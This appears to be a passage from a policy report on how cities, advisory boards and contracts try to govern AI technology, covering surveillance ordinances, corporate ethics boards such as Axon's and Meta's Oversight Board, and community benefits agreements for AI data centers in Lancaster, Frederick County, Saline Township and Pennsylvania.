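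Reviewers can also miss the AI in a tool. In 2019, Young, Katell and Krafft studied Seattle's surveillance ordinance and efforts in five other cities, and found notable cases in which government staff did not realize that a technology under review relied on algorithms or machine learning. The ordinances were written to reveal what a device records, and a description of a camera may leave out the software that decides which car to flag. San Diego's ordinance partly closes this gap because it calls for the algorithm in the impact report, but a later exemption for analysis software reopens it.

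### City panels on algorithms and data

Other city bodies have advised on a whole class of AI systems or on one large project. In 2018, New York created its Automated Decision Systems Task Force, among the first of its kind in the United States. Council member James Vacca had earlier proposed requiring agencies to publish the source code of the algorithms they used to make decisions about people. The city instead asked a group of officials and outside experts to study how it should handle such systems.

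The law did not require agencies to give the task force any information. In 2019 two of its members, Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, complained to the city council that the city had not identified a single system for them to examine. The final report that November therefore consisted mostly of general principles, such as better disclosure and a central office to manage algorithms.

The mayor accepted the idea of a central post and created the position of algorithms officer the same month. A new mayor folded the post into a larger technology office in early 2022, and a year later the state comptroller found that the city still had no effective framework for governing AI. A simple tally would count the post as advice the city followed and miss these later events. A separate 2022 law has lasted longer. It requires agencies to report each year on the algorithmic tools they use, which at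 least gives residents the list the task force never got.

In Toronto, an advisory panel had a stronger body behind it, Waterfront Toronto, the public agency in charge of the city's waterfront. The agency set up the panel of digital experts in 2018, when Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, wanted to build a high-tech district there with sensors throughout its streets and buildings. One panel member, Saadia Muzaffar, soon resigned in protest at how the agency was handling public concerns about privacy.

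The remaining members reviewed Sidewalk's full plan in 2019, found parts of it frustratingly abstract, and questioned whether some of the technology was necessary. That October, Sidewalk agreed to shrink the project to the original 12 acres and dropped its proposal for a new trust to manage the data it collected.

The panel probably contributed to these concessions, since data was its subject. But Waterfront Toronto could have ended the project if Sidewalk had refused them, and a residents' campaign was demanding that it do so. The panel's advice mattered because the agency it advised controlled the land. In May 2020 Sidewalk abandoned the district, blaming the economic uncertainty of the pandemic.

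### Axon and Google

Company councils usually have no such agency behind them. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras because the technology was not reliable enough, and Axon agreed not to sell it. At the time, this looked like one of the clearest cases of a company accepting limits from its own advisers.

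Three years later Axon asked the board about a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. The board voted 8–4 against it. Then, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. The board had not reviewed this plan, which was much larger than the police trial. Nine members resigned in June 2022, and Axon paused the project.

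The resignations may have achieved more than the vote because they brought Axon bad publicity, but members could resign only once. Axon replaced the board with a new advisory council that it created itself. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that could recognize the faces of about 7,000 people on a watch list. Axon had followed the 2019 advice for six years, but the advice did not require it to consult the former board or anyone in Edmonton. The Prince William Sound council at least had a contract that guaranteed its funding and independence.

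Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council never gave advice. The company announced it in March 2019, with eight members who would meet four times that year to discuss issues such as facial recognition. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member declined to serve. Google canceled the council about a week after announcing it, before its first meeting.

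Google had picked every member, so people affected by its products had no say in who joined the council, just as they had none in its closure. The employees had leverage because Google needed their work and goodwill, but they used it to end the council rather than to get one with more power.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has given an outside body more authority than any other company described here has. Its Oversight Board began hearing cases in 2020. When the board rules that Meta must remove or restore a post, Meta's rules require it to comply within seven days unless doing so would break the law. Meta must also reply publicly to the board's policy recommendations within 60 days, but it may reject them.

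In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board reviewed a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his political opponents with violence. Meta had left the video up because it considered the speech newsworthy. The board ordered Meta to remove it and recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months. Meta followed the order but declined the recommendation.

Unlike most bodies in this section, Meta's Oversight Board tracks what happens to its recommendations. It had made more than 300 by the end of 2025, and by the board's count, Meta had fully or partly carried out, or was still working on, about three quarters of them. In its best-known policy review, the board criticized a program that gave posts by celebrities and politicians extra protection from removal. Meta accepted 26 of the review's 32 recommendations in full or in part.

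These are high rates for advice that a company is free to reject, and some of the changes affected billions of users. But a small wording change counts as much as a costly reform in these figures, which also include partial measures and unfinished work. The board may also avoid asking for things it knows Meta will refuse. A fairer comparison would separate the recommendations that cost Meta money or reduced its traffic from those that did neither.

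The board's binding power covers very little of what happens on Meta's platforms. People sent the board almost 400,000 appeals in 2023, and it published about 50 decisions. Its rulings apply to individual posts and accounts, while Meta controls the algorithms that determine how many people see each post. Meta can also change the rules that the board interprets. In January 2025, the company ended its fact-checking program in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board objected in April that Meta had acted hastily, but it could not reverse the changes.

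Meta funds the board through a trust and cannot take the money back, which gives the members more protection than Axon's board members had. The board was still taking new cases in early 2026. Generally, only people with an account can appeal, so someone whom a post defames or endangers usually has to become a Meta user before asking the board for help.

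## What the AI data center agreements say

A court can enforce a data center company's contract with a city, whereas San Diego's council could set aside its privacy board's advice. How well the contract protects anyone depends on its wording. Until the summer of 2026, researchers had little to study beyond one agreement from Lancaster, Pennsylvania, because non-disclosure agreements covered many negotiations and local governments didn't call most of the resulting contracts benefits agreements.

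### Ten agreements

The Federation of American Scientists' *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* describes the group's search for the remaining agreements. Its staff started with articles by Brookings and Columbia Law School, which led them to Cedar Rapids, St. Louis and El Paso, and then searched local news for signs of a contract. They filed public records requests for texts they couldn't find online. The group's guide for local governments, *Before Breaking Ground* (2026), compares ten agreements, although its online summary still gives the total as eight.

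Only Lancaster's document is titled "community benefits agreement". Others have names like "development agreement" or "memorandum of agreement", and several are mainly tax deals with some benefits attached. All ten are with local governments rather than community groups, so none meets Gross's strict definition.

Some of the ten agreements that the guide describes as executed were unfinished. Frederick County, Maryland, had published only a draft, and the county executive rejected it four days after the guide came out. St. Louis had not yet produced a final community benefits agreement. The guide's source for Warrenton, Missouri, is a cost-benefit analysis of the deal. Pima County, Arizona, has a memorandum with explicit spending figures, but they are projections, and the company alone decides whether to pay.

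The guide counts how many of the ten mention each subject:

| Subject | Agreements that mention it |
|---|---|
| Compliance with the law | 10 |
| Taxes, transparency, remedies, corporate restructuring | 9 each |
| Public improvements, financial contributions | 8 each |
| Employment | 7 |
| Energy, water, mortgages and foreclosure | 6 each |
| Noise | 5 |
| Lighting, eminent domain (compulsory purchase of land) | 3 each |
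| Electronic waste | 2 |

An agreement can mention a topic but require little. Only two of the five agreements that cover noise set a decibel limit. One of those, in Festus, Missouri, repeats the existing city code, and the other was Frederick's rejected draft. DeKalb, Illinois, counts toward the energy total although its agreement makes clean energy optional. It also counts toward transparency, but the terms the guide lists there mostly protect secrecy. Building plans are confidential, and the company gets time to redact documents before the city answers a public records request.

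The guide's conclusion that none of the agreements contains binding employment requirements may be too harsh, since its own summaries describe three with financial consequences for missing job targets. Warrenton's developer must create at least 70 jobs over two phases or make extra payments. El Paso can reduce its tax grants if the company has fewer than 50 full-time employees, and St. Louis's terms set damages for hiring fewer people than agreed. But none of the three guarantees jobs for local residents.

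Some useful terms appear in only one place. In Festus, people living within 1,000 feet of the site can sell their homes through a buyout program until three years after the city issues an occupancy permit. St. Louis requires an annual noise report by an outside firm, but the requirement is in its land-use conditions rather than the CBA. A city with permit power can sometimes get firmer terms through such conditions, and several local officials told the federation that a CBA should supplement an ordinance rather than replace it.

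All of this describes what companies promised and doesn't show whether they kept those promises. Several people the federation interviewed knew of no data center that had closed, so clauses about clearing an abandoned site remain largely untested.

### What happens after a breach

Nine of the ten agreements include remedies. Warrenton is the exception in the guide's count, despite its extra payments for missing jobs.

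| Agreement | What the local government can do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | Seek a court order, or draw on a bank's guarantee for missed payments | Usually 30 to 60 days to cure |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | Suspend or end the agreement, sue, recover legal fees | 60 days to cure |
| DeKalb, Illinois | Seek damages or specific performance | 15 days to cure, extendable |
| Marysville, Ohio | End tax exemptions, recover up to three years' taxes if operations stop for over a year | 90 days to cure a material failure |
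| El Paso, Texas | Reduce tax grants or end the agreement | Full legal remedies only for unpaid city taxes |
| St. Louis, Missouri | Collect set damages for shortfalls in hiring or tax revenue | Other remedies possibly still under negotiation |
| Festus, Missouri | Sue after a meeting and mediation | 30 days to cure, no punitive or consequential damages |
| Pima County, Arizona | Sue, but not for specific performance | Renewable energy disputes go only to non-binding mediation |
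| Frederick County, Maryland (rejected draft) | Seek damages | 60 days to cure, non-binding arbitration before a lawsuit |

Many of these remedies work best when a breach can be given a dollar value. If a company misses a hiring target, for example, El Paso can cut its tax grant to match the shortfall. Cutting the grant is a clumsy response to a noisy generator, but the city's main alternative is to end the whole agreement.

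Pima County has even less power to enforce the company's promise to match its electricity use with renewable energy credits. If the company stops doing so, the two sides must meet and then try mediation, but the company can refuse whatever the mediator suggests. The county can't take the dispute to court.

A sale can also weaken remedies. Marysville's agreement lets the developer transfer its duties to an affiliate, a merger partner or a buyer of its assets without the city's approval. The original company is freed from liability once that company gives notice. Frederick's draft would have required the county's written approval for any transfer, although the county could not have withheld it unreasonably.

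### Money given and money forgone

Cedar Rapids is the clearest example of a seemingly large community fund that is small compared with the company's tax relief. The company will pay $18 million into a "betterment fund" over the life of the project. Its 70% property tax rebate is worth an estimated $529 million, according to the guide. The company will therefore pay the fund about 3.4 cents for every dollar of rebate.

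But local government might not have collected the rebated taxes anyway, because the company might have built elsewhere without the rebate. The guide puts expected property taxes at up to $1 billion. With the deal, local government would keep about $471 million of that, and the fund would bring the total to $489 million. Without the deal, local government would collect $1 billion if the company came anyway and nothing if it didn't. On these figures, the deal makes financial sense only if the company had less than a 49% chance of coming without it. Leaving out the fund lowers that threshold to 47%, so the fund barely affects whether the deal was worth making. The calculation ignores the cost of serving the site and the value of getting money sooner.

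El Paso's tax relief for the first phase is worth around $110 million if the company invests $800 million and creates 50 jobs. That is $2.2 million per job if the company creates only the minimum. Festus will receive $40 million in community payments over ten years and $5 million for a fire station, but only if the developers get their tax abatement. The abatement covers all personal property tax for five years, then 95% for ten years and 75% for another ten.

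St. Louis and Lancaster avoided this trade. St. Louis's developer agreed not to seek any abatement and to pay $30 per square foot, or almost $16 million. Lancaster's developers receive no tax breaks from the city, according to the City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement*. State tax breaks are separate and hard to trace. The Federation of American Scientists' *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development* cites figures from Good Jobs First, a group that tracks corporate subsidies. Of the 36 states with data center subsidies, only 11 disclose which companies receive them.

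Nobody can confidently predict what a data center will be worth in 15 years, so the guide recommends that governments grant tax exemptions only if they can be renegotiated after five years. A company would probably want something in return for accepting that risk, but a fixed payment for 20 years puts the risk on the city.

### Lancaster: what each side gave

Lancaster's council approved its agreement on November 20, 2025, even though residents had asked it to delay or reject the deal (LancasterOnline, *Lancaster City Council votes to approve data center benefits agreement*, 2025). The project has three data centers on two campuses, totaling about 2 million square feet. The clauses below come from the City of Lancaster's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2025), an unsigned draft from that November. Columbia Law School's analysis of the signed agreement describes the same main terms, but the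 signed version may differ from the draft in its details.

The city negotiated with Chirisa Technology Parks, the project developer. The draft names three other companies as parties, each of which owns part of the land. Clause 9.5.2 limits an owner's liability to its interest in the property, as long as the owner passes its duties on to any buyer. A court that found a serious breach could therefore reach the land and buildings but not the other assets of the firms behind them.

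Clause 12.1 says the agreement is neither a condition of the city's earlier approvals nor related to any future ones. This may help the city, because a payment demanded in return for a permit could face the constitutional tests for exactions. The clause also shows that the city had little left to withhold by November. Its zoning officer had advised in February 2025 that existing zoning allowed the data centers, and demolition was under way by August.

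The city could still offer the project an exemption from the zoning requirements it was preparing for data centers. Under clause 12.2, those requirements will not affect the project's design, construction or operation. The west campus gets the exemption only if its owner submits development plans within two years, and it must also follow the city's ordinary rules for land development.

This exemption may cover every data center Lancaster ever has. According to WHP 580's *Lancaster Council Votes on Data Center Agreement* (2025), Mayor Danene Sorace said the city had no space for others. If she is right, the new rules won't apply to any data center unless the west campus misses its deadline.

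The owners' duties start later than the city's. Under clause 10.2, an owner owes almost nothing until it has every approval it needs to operate, with no appeals pending, has closed on a construction loan, and has started building. The only exception is a $250,000 payment, due within 30 days, for planning how to spend the community money. The clause doesn't delay the city's promise to exempt the project from new zoning rules.

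By December 2025, construction had begun on the first site while a resident's appeal was still pending, according to Keystone Newsroom's *Lancaster residents oppose plans for new AI data centers* (2025). If the appeal concerned one of the required approvals, the owner could keep building before the agreement's noise limits and most of its payments took effect, and residents would delay their own protection by appealing.

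The loan requirement could also let a company that builds without borrowing argue that its duties never began. Other clauses set payment dates for such a company, but clause 10.2 overrides anything to the contrary and makes no exception for it. A court might reject the argument because it would make those other clauses pointless, but the city would have to litigate the question, which one more phrase in the agreement could have settled.

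### Lancaster: energy, noise and water

Clause 3.3 requires all the electricity for the data centers to be "derived from clean energy sources". The definition includes nuclear power and renewable energy certificates from anywhere in the United States. A certificate records that someone generated a certain amount of renewable power, and buying one doesn't change the electricity that reaches Lancaster.

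The agreement lasts 20 years, but an owner can satisfy clause 3.3 for the whole period with a ten-year contract for clean power. Before a building opens, the owner only has to show that the contract exists, and a statement from the tenant is enough proof. Owners must also report each building's energy sources to the city council every April, but if a report in year 12 showed that a building had stopped buying clean power, the city would have no claim under this clause.

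An owner can also pay to commit to less than the full requirement. If its ten-year contract covers at least 80% of the electricity, it pays $2.5 million for a building on the east campus or $5 million for one on the west campus. If the contract covers only 60%, the payment doubles. An owner that can't reach 60% must meet the full requirement every year or face the agreement's general remedies. The agreement doesn't state how much electricity the buildings will use, an omission Columbia Law School also criticizes, so residents can't tell whether the payments are large enough to discourage owners from committing to less.

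Clause 3.1 bars a campus from being louder at nearby homes than the area was before construction. The baseline is the quietest hour measured there, with separate limits for day and night. Columbia Law School and the Federation of American Scientists both point out that the noise limit contains no figure in decibels, but it is stricter than that suggests because the measurements will supply the numbers. Each campus has its own limit, though, so two campuses that both comply could together exceed the original noise level.

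The provisions for checking compliance are weaker. Clause 5.2 requires one test when the buildings on a campus are complete. After that, the owner has to check its own compliance only if a resident complains and the city finds the complaint reasonable. The city can request this check only once every two years, so if a cooling system became louder a month after a test, neighbors could wait 23 months for the next one. The clause doesn't stop the city from paying for its own measurements, but it gives the city no right to enter the site like the one the Montana groups have at the Stillwater mines.

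The limit on municipal water is easier to check because it is a clear number that the city should be able to compare with a meter reading. Each campus may use no more than 20,000 gallons a day, whereas the City of Lancaster says the previous user averaged 100,000 to 125,000. By contrast, the owners need only "reasonably maximize" their use of rainwater for irrigation.

### Lancaster: money and enforcement

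The owners will contribute $20 million, half to the Lancaster County Community Foundation and half to a city fund for sustainability and clean energy. Columbia Law School reports a total of $20.25 million, but the draft counts the $250,000 planning payment toward the $20 million. All of it depends on the two buildings on the east campus. Each building triggers $5 million around the time its owner secures financing and another $5 million when it opens, so the community would receive $10 million if the companies built only one. The west campus, with about half of the planned floor space, adds nothing to these contributions.

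Clause 8.1.3 gives control of the foundation's half to a committee of six, which decides by majority. The members are:

- the city's director of planning and economic development
- someone appointed by the mayor with the council's consent
- one representative from each of the two east campus owners
- an officer or board member of the county's economic development company
- a representative of the foundation

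The mayor could choose someone who lives near the site, but no seat is reserved for a neighbor. The companies hold a third of the votes on how to spend money meant to benefit people who live nearby. They can also audit the spending every year, and the city must consult them about its own half.

The owners must provide two letters of credit, one for $20 million to secure their contributions and another for $10 million to secure the clean energy payments. If an owner misses a payment, the city can draw on a letter. Once the city has this security, clause 9.2 makes drawing on it the only remedy for a missed payment, so the city may be unable to recover the full amount if the letter is too small.

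The second letter of credit might not cover everything an owner owes. It shrinks by $2.5 million each time a building opens with a contract for fully clean power, so it would be worth $5 million after both east campus buildings complied. If the west campus then opened with a contract for only 60% clean power, its owner would owe $10 million. The city could draw $5 million from the letter and might have no way to collect the rest. The City of Lancaster's public summary lists going to court as an alternative to using the letter, but that is a broader remedy than the draft allows.

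Enforcement is stronger for everything else. After notice, the company usually has 30 days to fix a problem, or 60 if it has started but can't reasonably finish sooner. If the problem remains, the city can ask a court for an injunction or specific performance. Both sides agree in clause 9.4, much as the parties did at Stillwater, that money would not be an adequate remedy. According to the city's summary, a court could even order the data centers to stop operating.

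Only the city can use these powers against the companies, because clause 13.3 rules out third-party beneficiaries. Columbia Law School warns that small governments may lack the staff and money to take on large companies. If the city lacks them, residents and community groups can't enforce the agreement in its place.

### When an agreement binds the public

A coalition that waives its right to sue gives up something that belongs to its members, but a city that promises not to apply a future law does so on behalf of everyone, including people who move there later. Lancaster made this promise for one set of zoning rules. DeKalb went further by exempting the developers from local ordinances passed after the project's approval, unless the developers choose to accept them.

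Catellus, a property company, wanted to build a data center campus on the site of a former aluminum plant in Frederick County. In a draft agreement, it offered benefits worth about $110 million. According to the county's *Community Benefit Agreement Feedback* (2026), these included $30 million to renovate an elementary school and $40 million for a community center and recreational space. In return, the county would have fixed the site's zoning and development standards for eight years, with a possible five-year extension.

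The draft defined an "Impairing Action" as any county action that reduced density, restricted use or otherwise undermined the developer's ability to build. Such an action would automatically have breached the agreement and paused the developer's deadlines for as long as the action lasted. The county might then have had to return money and pay penalties. It could still have applied county-wide rules for health, safety or welfare.

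If a council elected in 2030 had wanted fewer buildings on this site because traffic was worse than expected, it could still have changed the zoning, but the county might have had to return money it had already spent on the school. The draft also committed the county to paying for its own legal defense of the project's approvals, according to WCBM's *Frederick data center deal promises $110M. What does the developer get?* (2026). If residents had challenged those approvals in court, their taxes would have helped pay for the county's defense.

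There was a reasonable case for the bargain. A company about to spend billions wants to know that the rules won't change halfway through. Relating to Real Estate's *DRRAs Protect Developers from New Laws* explains that, by default, a developer in Maryland gains protected rights only once visible, lawful construction begins. Catellus already had similar protection on part of the site. It offered to cut the planned data center space by about 20% and its use of drinking water by 80%, and accepted a noise limit of 55 decibels where zoning allowed 70. The water cut depended on a new system for reusing wastewater.

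In 2016, a Maryland appeals court also upheld a similar agreement, which shielded another property in Frederick County from later local laws, over the objections of an environmental group and neighbors. According to Midpage's *Cleanwater Linganore Inc. v. Frederick*, the county had since changed its rules on buffers around water, and the group said the new rules should apply to the site. The county's own law limits such a freeze to eight years plus an extension of up to five (Frederick County Council, 2020), while Lancaster's agreement runs for 20.

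County executive Jessica Fitzwater rejected the Frederick deal on September 14, 2026, and extended the county's pause on data center applications until July 2027 (Frederick Pulse's *County Executive Rejects Community Benefits Agreement* (2026)). If she had accepted it, the planning commission and county council would still have had to review it. The draft contained no tax rebate, so comparing the money the public would receive with the money it would forgo would have made the deal look generous. But the main thing the public would have given up was the freedom to change the rules, which is much harder to put a dollar value on.

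### What the computers are for

Lancaster's agreement calls the project an "AI Hub" and says it will host applications for businesses, schools and government. It names the first tenant, CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for developing and running AI. But none of the owners' duties concerns what the project's computers are used for. The computers could train a medical model or run software that screens rental applicants, and the same limits on noise and water would apply.

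CoreWeave isn't a party to the agreement. Its main role in the text is to certify, if an owner asks, that it has a contract for clean electricity. The owners must set up a process for complaints about "the use of" the site, and a resident could try using it to object to a particular AI system. The owners would have to investigate under the procedures they had adopted, but they have not promised to change or stop anything a tenant runs. They may not know what is running there, because CoreWeave's customers decide how to use the computing power they rent.

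The other nine agreements appear to be no different. None of the 15 subjects in the federation's comparison covers how an AI system behaves, who may use it or whom it may be used on. The closest provision in the guide's summaries is a promise in the El Paso agreement to follow "legitimate and ethical business practices", but that refers to city rules and anti-corruption laws.

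## How communities won, lost or sold their say in data center disputes

The ten contracts show what companies promised, but not why some local governments got firmer terms than others. Press reports from 2025 and 2026 help explain the differences because they describe what each side could threaten before signing. In Saline Township, Michigan, for example, the developer had the stronger threat.

### Saline Township's settlement

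Saline Township is a farming community of 2,277 people near Ann Arbor. In September 2025 its board voted 4–1 against rezoning 575 acres for a data center that would occupy 250 of them. The developer, Related Digital, sued two days later, according to Planet Detroit (2025).

Related and the landowners accused the township of exclusionary zoning, or unreasonably keeping out a legitimate land use. Michigan law generally bars local governments from completely banning a land use for which there is a demonstrated need, and the township had no industrial areas. The township's attorneys warned that Related could add a claim for damages. Tim Bruneau, a resident, said the attorneys scared the board by mentioning a $50 million judgment against another Michigan community. Fred Lucas, the township's attorney, had called such an outcome rare, but a judgment that size would have cost Saline Township about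 $22,000 per resident.

Lucas also worried that if the private tenant left, Related could bring in a public institution instead. The township would then have a data center that paid no taxes and that it couldn't control, he told The Sun Times News.

The board decided in October to settle. It still had some room to bargain, and asked for $8 million for fire services instead of the $5 million Related had offered, according to The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response*. The result was a consent judgment, a settlement that a court adopts as its own order. Its main terms are:

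- $8 million for fire services, $4 million to preserve farmland and $2 million for community projects
- a noise limit of 55 decibels
- no use of water for cooling, and replacement of any neighbor's well that fails
- about 200 acres kept as farmland, wetland and open space
- a commitment not to expand, and a fund for closing the site

Lucas called the settlement "the lesser of two evils". Bruneau thought the township should have asked for far more or refused to settle. The noise limit is at least a number that a court can enforce, and most of the ten contracts have no such number.

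Residents then tried to reopen the decision. In January 2026 the board rezoned the land as the court had ordered, but two weeks later it restored the agricultural zoning. That left voters with no rezoning to overturn in a referendum, and the project continued under the consent judgment (ClickOnDetroit's *Saline Township residents frustrated after zoning vote blocks referendum* (2026)). Kathryn Haushalter, who owns land nearby, asked to join the lawsuit, arguing that the township had never voted in public to settle it. A judge refused because the case had closed and her request came too late, Planet Detroit reported.

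### A tax break without a cap

The consent judgment also required the township to approve a 12-year, 50% cut in the project's property taxes. The township said it had agreed to this when the project was worth $4.8 billion. By July 2026 the developer valued the project at $43 billion, which made the cut worth about $147 million a year.

On July 14 the board approved the tax break for only the original $4.8 billion. This cap would have reduced the tax break's value to less than $20 million a year, according to Bridge Michigan's *Massive data center wins local tax break* (2026). Three days later the board voted 5–0 to remove the cap. Its attorney had warned that the cap would violate the consent judgment and could lead to damages and legal costs (Planet Detroit, 2026).

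The settlement's $14 million equals about five weeks of this tax break. The township alone settled the case, but most of the money at stake would have gone to other public bodies, including about $105 million a year for state and local education and $27 million for the county.

Even with the full tax break, the project would pay about $147 million a year in taxes. In 2025 Related had forecast at least $1.6 million a year for the township and $8 million for local schools. So the public didn't lose revenue it had expected, but the township had given up its chance to renegotiate when the project's value rose ninefold. In August, Haushalter and an attorney asked the State Tax Commission to reject the tax break, arguing that the township had skipped required steps (WNOV's *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break* (2026)).

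### What secrecy does to bargaining

Two weeks after the consent judgment, OpenAI, Oracle and Related announced that the site would be part of Stargate, OpenAI and Oracle's data center program. According to Bridge Michigan, residents already knew that Related was the developer, but OpenAI and Oracle revealed their involvement only then. Oracle executive Pitcock (2025) explained that Oracle will be the tenant and operate the data center for its customer, OpenAI. Construction was well under way by April 2026, though in late September WJR's *Oracle Details Benefits, Resource Plans for Saline Data Center Project* (2026) still described it as a planned campus.

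Companies often have local officials sign non-disclosure agreements, which may cover the company's name, its electricity needs or the tax breaks it wants. Companies have ordinary reasons for this, such as stopping landowners from raising their prices. But an official who has signed may be unable to tell residents which company is coming, or to ask another town what the same company paid there. Residents can't organize against a project they haven't heard of, so the officials bargain alone. If the officials don't know who the tenant is, they can't judge how much a month's delay would cost it.

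Greg LeRoy directs Good Jobs First, which tracks corporate subsidies. LeRoy (2026), in *‘Community Benefits’ from a Hyperscale Data Center are a Mighty Tall Order*, calls for a ban on these agreements. He also wants 90 days' notice of each project, at least three public hearings, and an unredacted application that names the end user.

These rules would not reveal everything if the electricity contracts stayed secret. In December 2025 Michigan's utility regulator conditionally approved two contracts to supply the Saline site. It denied the attorney general's request for a contested case, a hearing at which the parties can test the evidence. She appealed in April 2026 (Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Files Appeal of MPSC Approval of DTE’s Saline Data Center* (2026)). The utility and the companies say the data center won't raise other customers' rates. The attorney general argues that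 the heavily redacted contracts don't prove this, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center* (2026).

### Gifts and pledges

The Saline data center is subject to both court-enforceable terms and companies' public promises. The township can go back to court if the data center breaks the noise limit. Oracle has also said it will pay its own electricity costs, but the reported terms of the consent judgment don't include that promise, so residents must rely on the regulator or on Oracle's word. OpenAI described its own promises for the site as "a clear set of commitments" in *Building the infrastructure for the Intelligence Age in Michigan* (2026). Breaking a public promise can embarrass a company, but the promise doesn't give the township the remedies of a court order.

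The companies' $10 million gift to the local recreation center came in June 2026, more than seven months after the settlement secured their right to build. The gift is substantial compared with the $14 million they owe under the settlement, but the township couldn't have bargained for it because by then it had nothing to offer in return.

Early gifts don't always win approval. According to Hoplamazian, the developers of Project Tango in Florida offered to hide their building behind a small forest, but the project still failed. Maryland's energy office has told counties to draw up "wish lists" for data center companies. A wish list can help a county if its items are written into a contract with deadlines and remedies. Otherwise it encourages officials to think about what they want to receive before deciding what limits the project needs.

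### Frederick County and Monterey Park

Frederick County, Maryland, turned down the largest offer in these disputes. Opponents of data centers had earlier sought a referendum without success. Catellus then offered a package worth about $110 million, with terms that would also have restricted later changes to the county's rules. The county executive rejected the deal on September 14, 2026. *Maryland data center developers offer residents biggest-ever US community benefits package*, published by Tom's Hardware the same day, cited a report by The Information that such offers showed developers were getting better at overcoming local resistance.

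The county's leverage was its power to withhold approvals, which it kept by extending its pause on applications until July 2027. Residents had no direct vote, so their protection depended on an official who agreed with them. They also did not get the money for a school and a community center. Catellus or another company could return with a new offer when the pause ends.

Residents of Monterey Park, California, a city of about 60,000 people east of Los Angeles, organized against a proposed data center. The city council imposed a temporary moratorium in January 2026, and voters later approved a ban on data centers. Under California law, a city council generally can't repeal a measure that voters have adopted unless the measure allows it or voters agree. The ban is therefore harder to undo than Frederick's pause, which officials could end.

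A ban gives residents the strongest say over siting, but it brings them no payments, and a company can still serve users in Monterey Park from a data center in the next city. A ban would also be riskier in Michigan, where a developer could bring the kind of lawsuit that Saline Township faced. Pennsylvania law likewise requires municipalities to allow every kind of land use somewhere, as PennFuture's *Governor Shapiro's Data Center Executive Order*, written with the nonprofit law firm Fair Shake, points out. Opposition that would stop a project in one state can therefore lead to an expensive lawsuit in another.

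### Illinois

People in McLean County, Illinois, are still arguing about whether a community benefits agreement would be worth having. Howell (2026), in *What a data center developer's community benefits agreement could mean*, reported in October that some saw these agreements as a tool for building trust and others as empty promises. Experience elsewhere supports both views. At the Stillwater mines, the two sides came to trust each other under a contract that gave community groups inspections, data and paid experts. Without such rights in their agreement, McLean County's residents would have to trust a company before they had any way to check on it.

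A lawsuit may not help residents if their own officials favor a data center, because judicial deference to a county board protects opponents only when the board is on their side. In Sangamon County, also in central Illinois, a July 2026 lawsuit over a data center sought judicial review. A judge dismissed it before trial in November, citing the county board's authority over zoning and other matters (Raju, 2026, *Judge dismisses county’s first data center lawsuit*).

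Environmental groups got further in Wisconsin. In October 2026, Midwest Environmental Advocates announced a settlement that would lead to a statewide environmental review of data center development (*Legal Settlement Secured by MEA and Sierra Club*). A review can give communities facts they need to bargain, but it doesn't by itself let them refuse a project.

### What a canceled project proves

Supporters of benefits agreements argue that communities now have more power to demand good terms. Dana Kuhnline of the regional coalition ReImagine Appalachia told Cheuk that communities had been in a weak position against companies like Google and Meta two years earlier. Since then, opposition has become a real risk for companies. According to the news site Heatmap, which Cheuk cites, companies or officials canceled at least 20 proposed data centers, representing more than $41.7 billion in investment,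 after local pushback in the first three months of 2026.

A data center proposal cancelled after a protest may have been cancelled for another reason. Pennsylvania's August 2026 executive order describes most data center proposals in the state as speculative, with no identified user. The order cites reports of more than 100 proposed facilities, while the state's environmental department had received permit applications for only 20. Some of the projects that opponents appear to have stopped might have failed anyway for lack of a tenant or an electricity supply.

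Press reports are better evidence of why officials made a decision when they give its timing and the officials' stated reason. Saline's board reversed its tax vote within three days, after a specific legal warning, so the consent judgment very likely caused the reversal. Frederick's rejection is harder to explain, because public opposition, the restrictions on future rules and the coming election could all have played a part.

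Reporters also tend to cover disputes, so they may miss a town that quietly approved a data center or a company that dropped a site before announcing it. A researcher could start with every request to connect a large data center to the grid, then compare projects that met organized opposition with similar ones that didn't. Utilities would have to release those requests, which companies often want to keep secret.

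### Pennsylvania's executive order

State governments can strengthen a town's position by requiring local approval before they issue their own permits. Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro did this in August 2026, after the state senate declined to act on a bill containing his data center standards. Summaries of his order differ on what it requires. Columbia Gorge News wrote that it gave communities "veto power", while his office announced that all data center proposals seeking state permits would have to meet his standards.

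The text of the order creates two routes for data centers with a peak demand above 25 megawatts:

| | Developer signs a consent order accepting the standards | Developer doesn't sign |
|---|---|---|
| When state review begins | Before local approvals are complete | After all local approvals and any water authorization |
| When the state issues permits | One at a time, after local approvals | Only after it has reviewed every application |
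| State sales tax exemption | Available | Not available to new applicants who don't meet the standards |

A developer can therefore refuse the standards and still build, but it will probably have to wait longer. PennFuture thinks avoiding that delay could be a strong incentive to accept the standards, because a data center may lose millions of dollars in revenue every day it isn't operating. Neither route lets the state issue permits without local approval, but a court could overturn a town's refusal if the town had unlawfully excluded data centers.

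Governor Shapiro's executive order mentions community benefits agreements only once, when it directs a state department to prepare advice on them for local governments. The requirement described in Cheuk and Morgan Lewis' *Governor Shapiro Issues Executive Order Imposing New Requirements for Data Centers* (2026) comes instead from the state's template for the consent order. Under the template, a developer that signs must offer municipal and county officials an agreement that covers matters such as noise, traffic, air quality and emergency planning. The developer has no duty to negotiate with residents, and different developers may negotiate different versions of the template.

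The template's job requirements are modest. A developer must create 50 permanent full-time jobs within four years and pay full-time employees at least $1.5 million a year in total, or $30,000 for each of the 50. The pollution rules should be easier for neighbors to use, because the developer must install at least three air monitors and give the public access to the readings.

Violations can bring fines of $25,000 to $100,000 a day. If PennFuture is right about the cost of delay, a company might pay the fine to keep a profitable data center running. The state can also take away a permit, which would hurt the company much more. Residents can complain to the state, but they have to persuade it to act.

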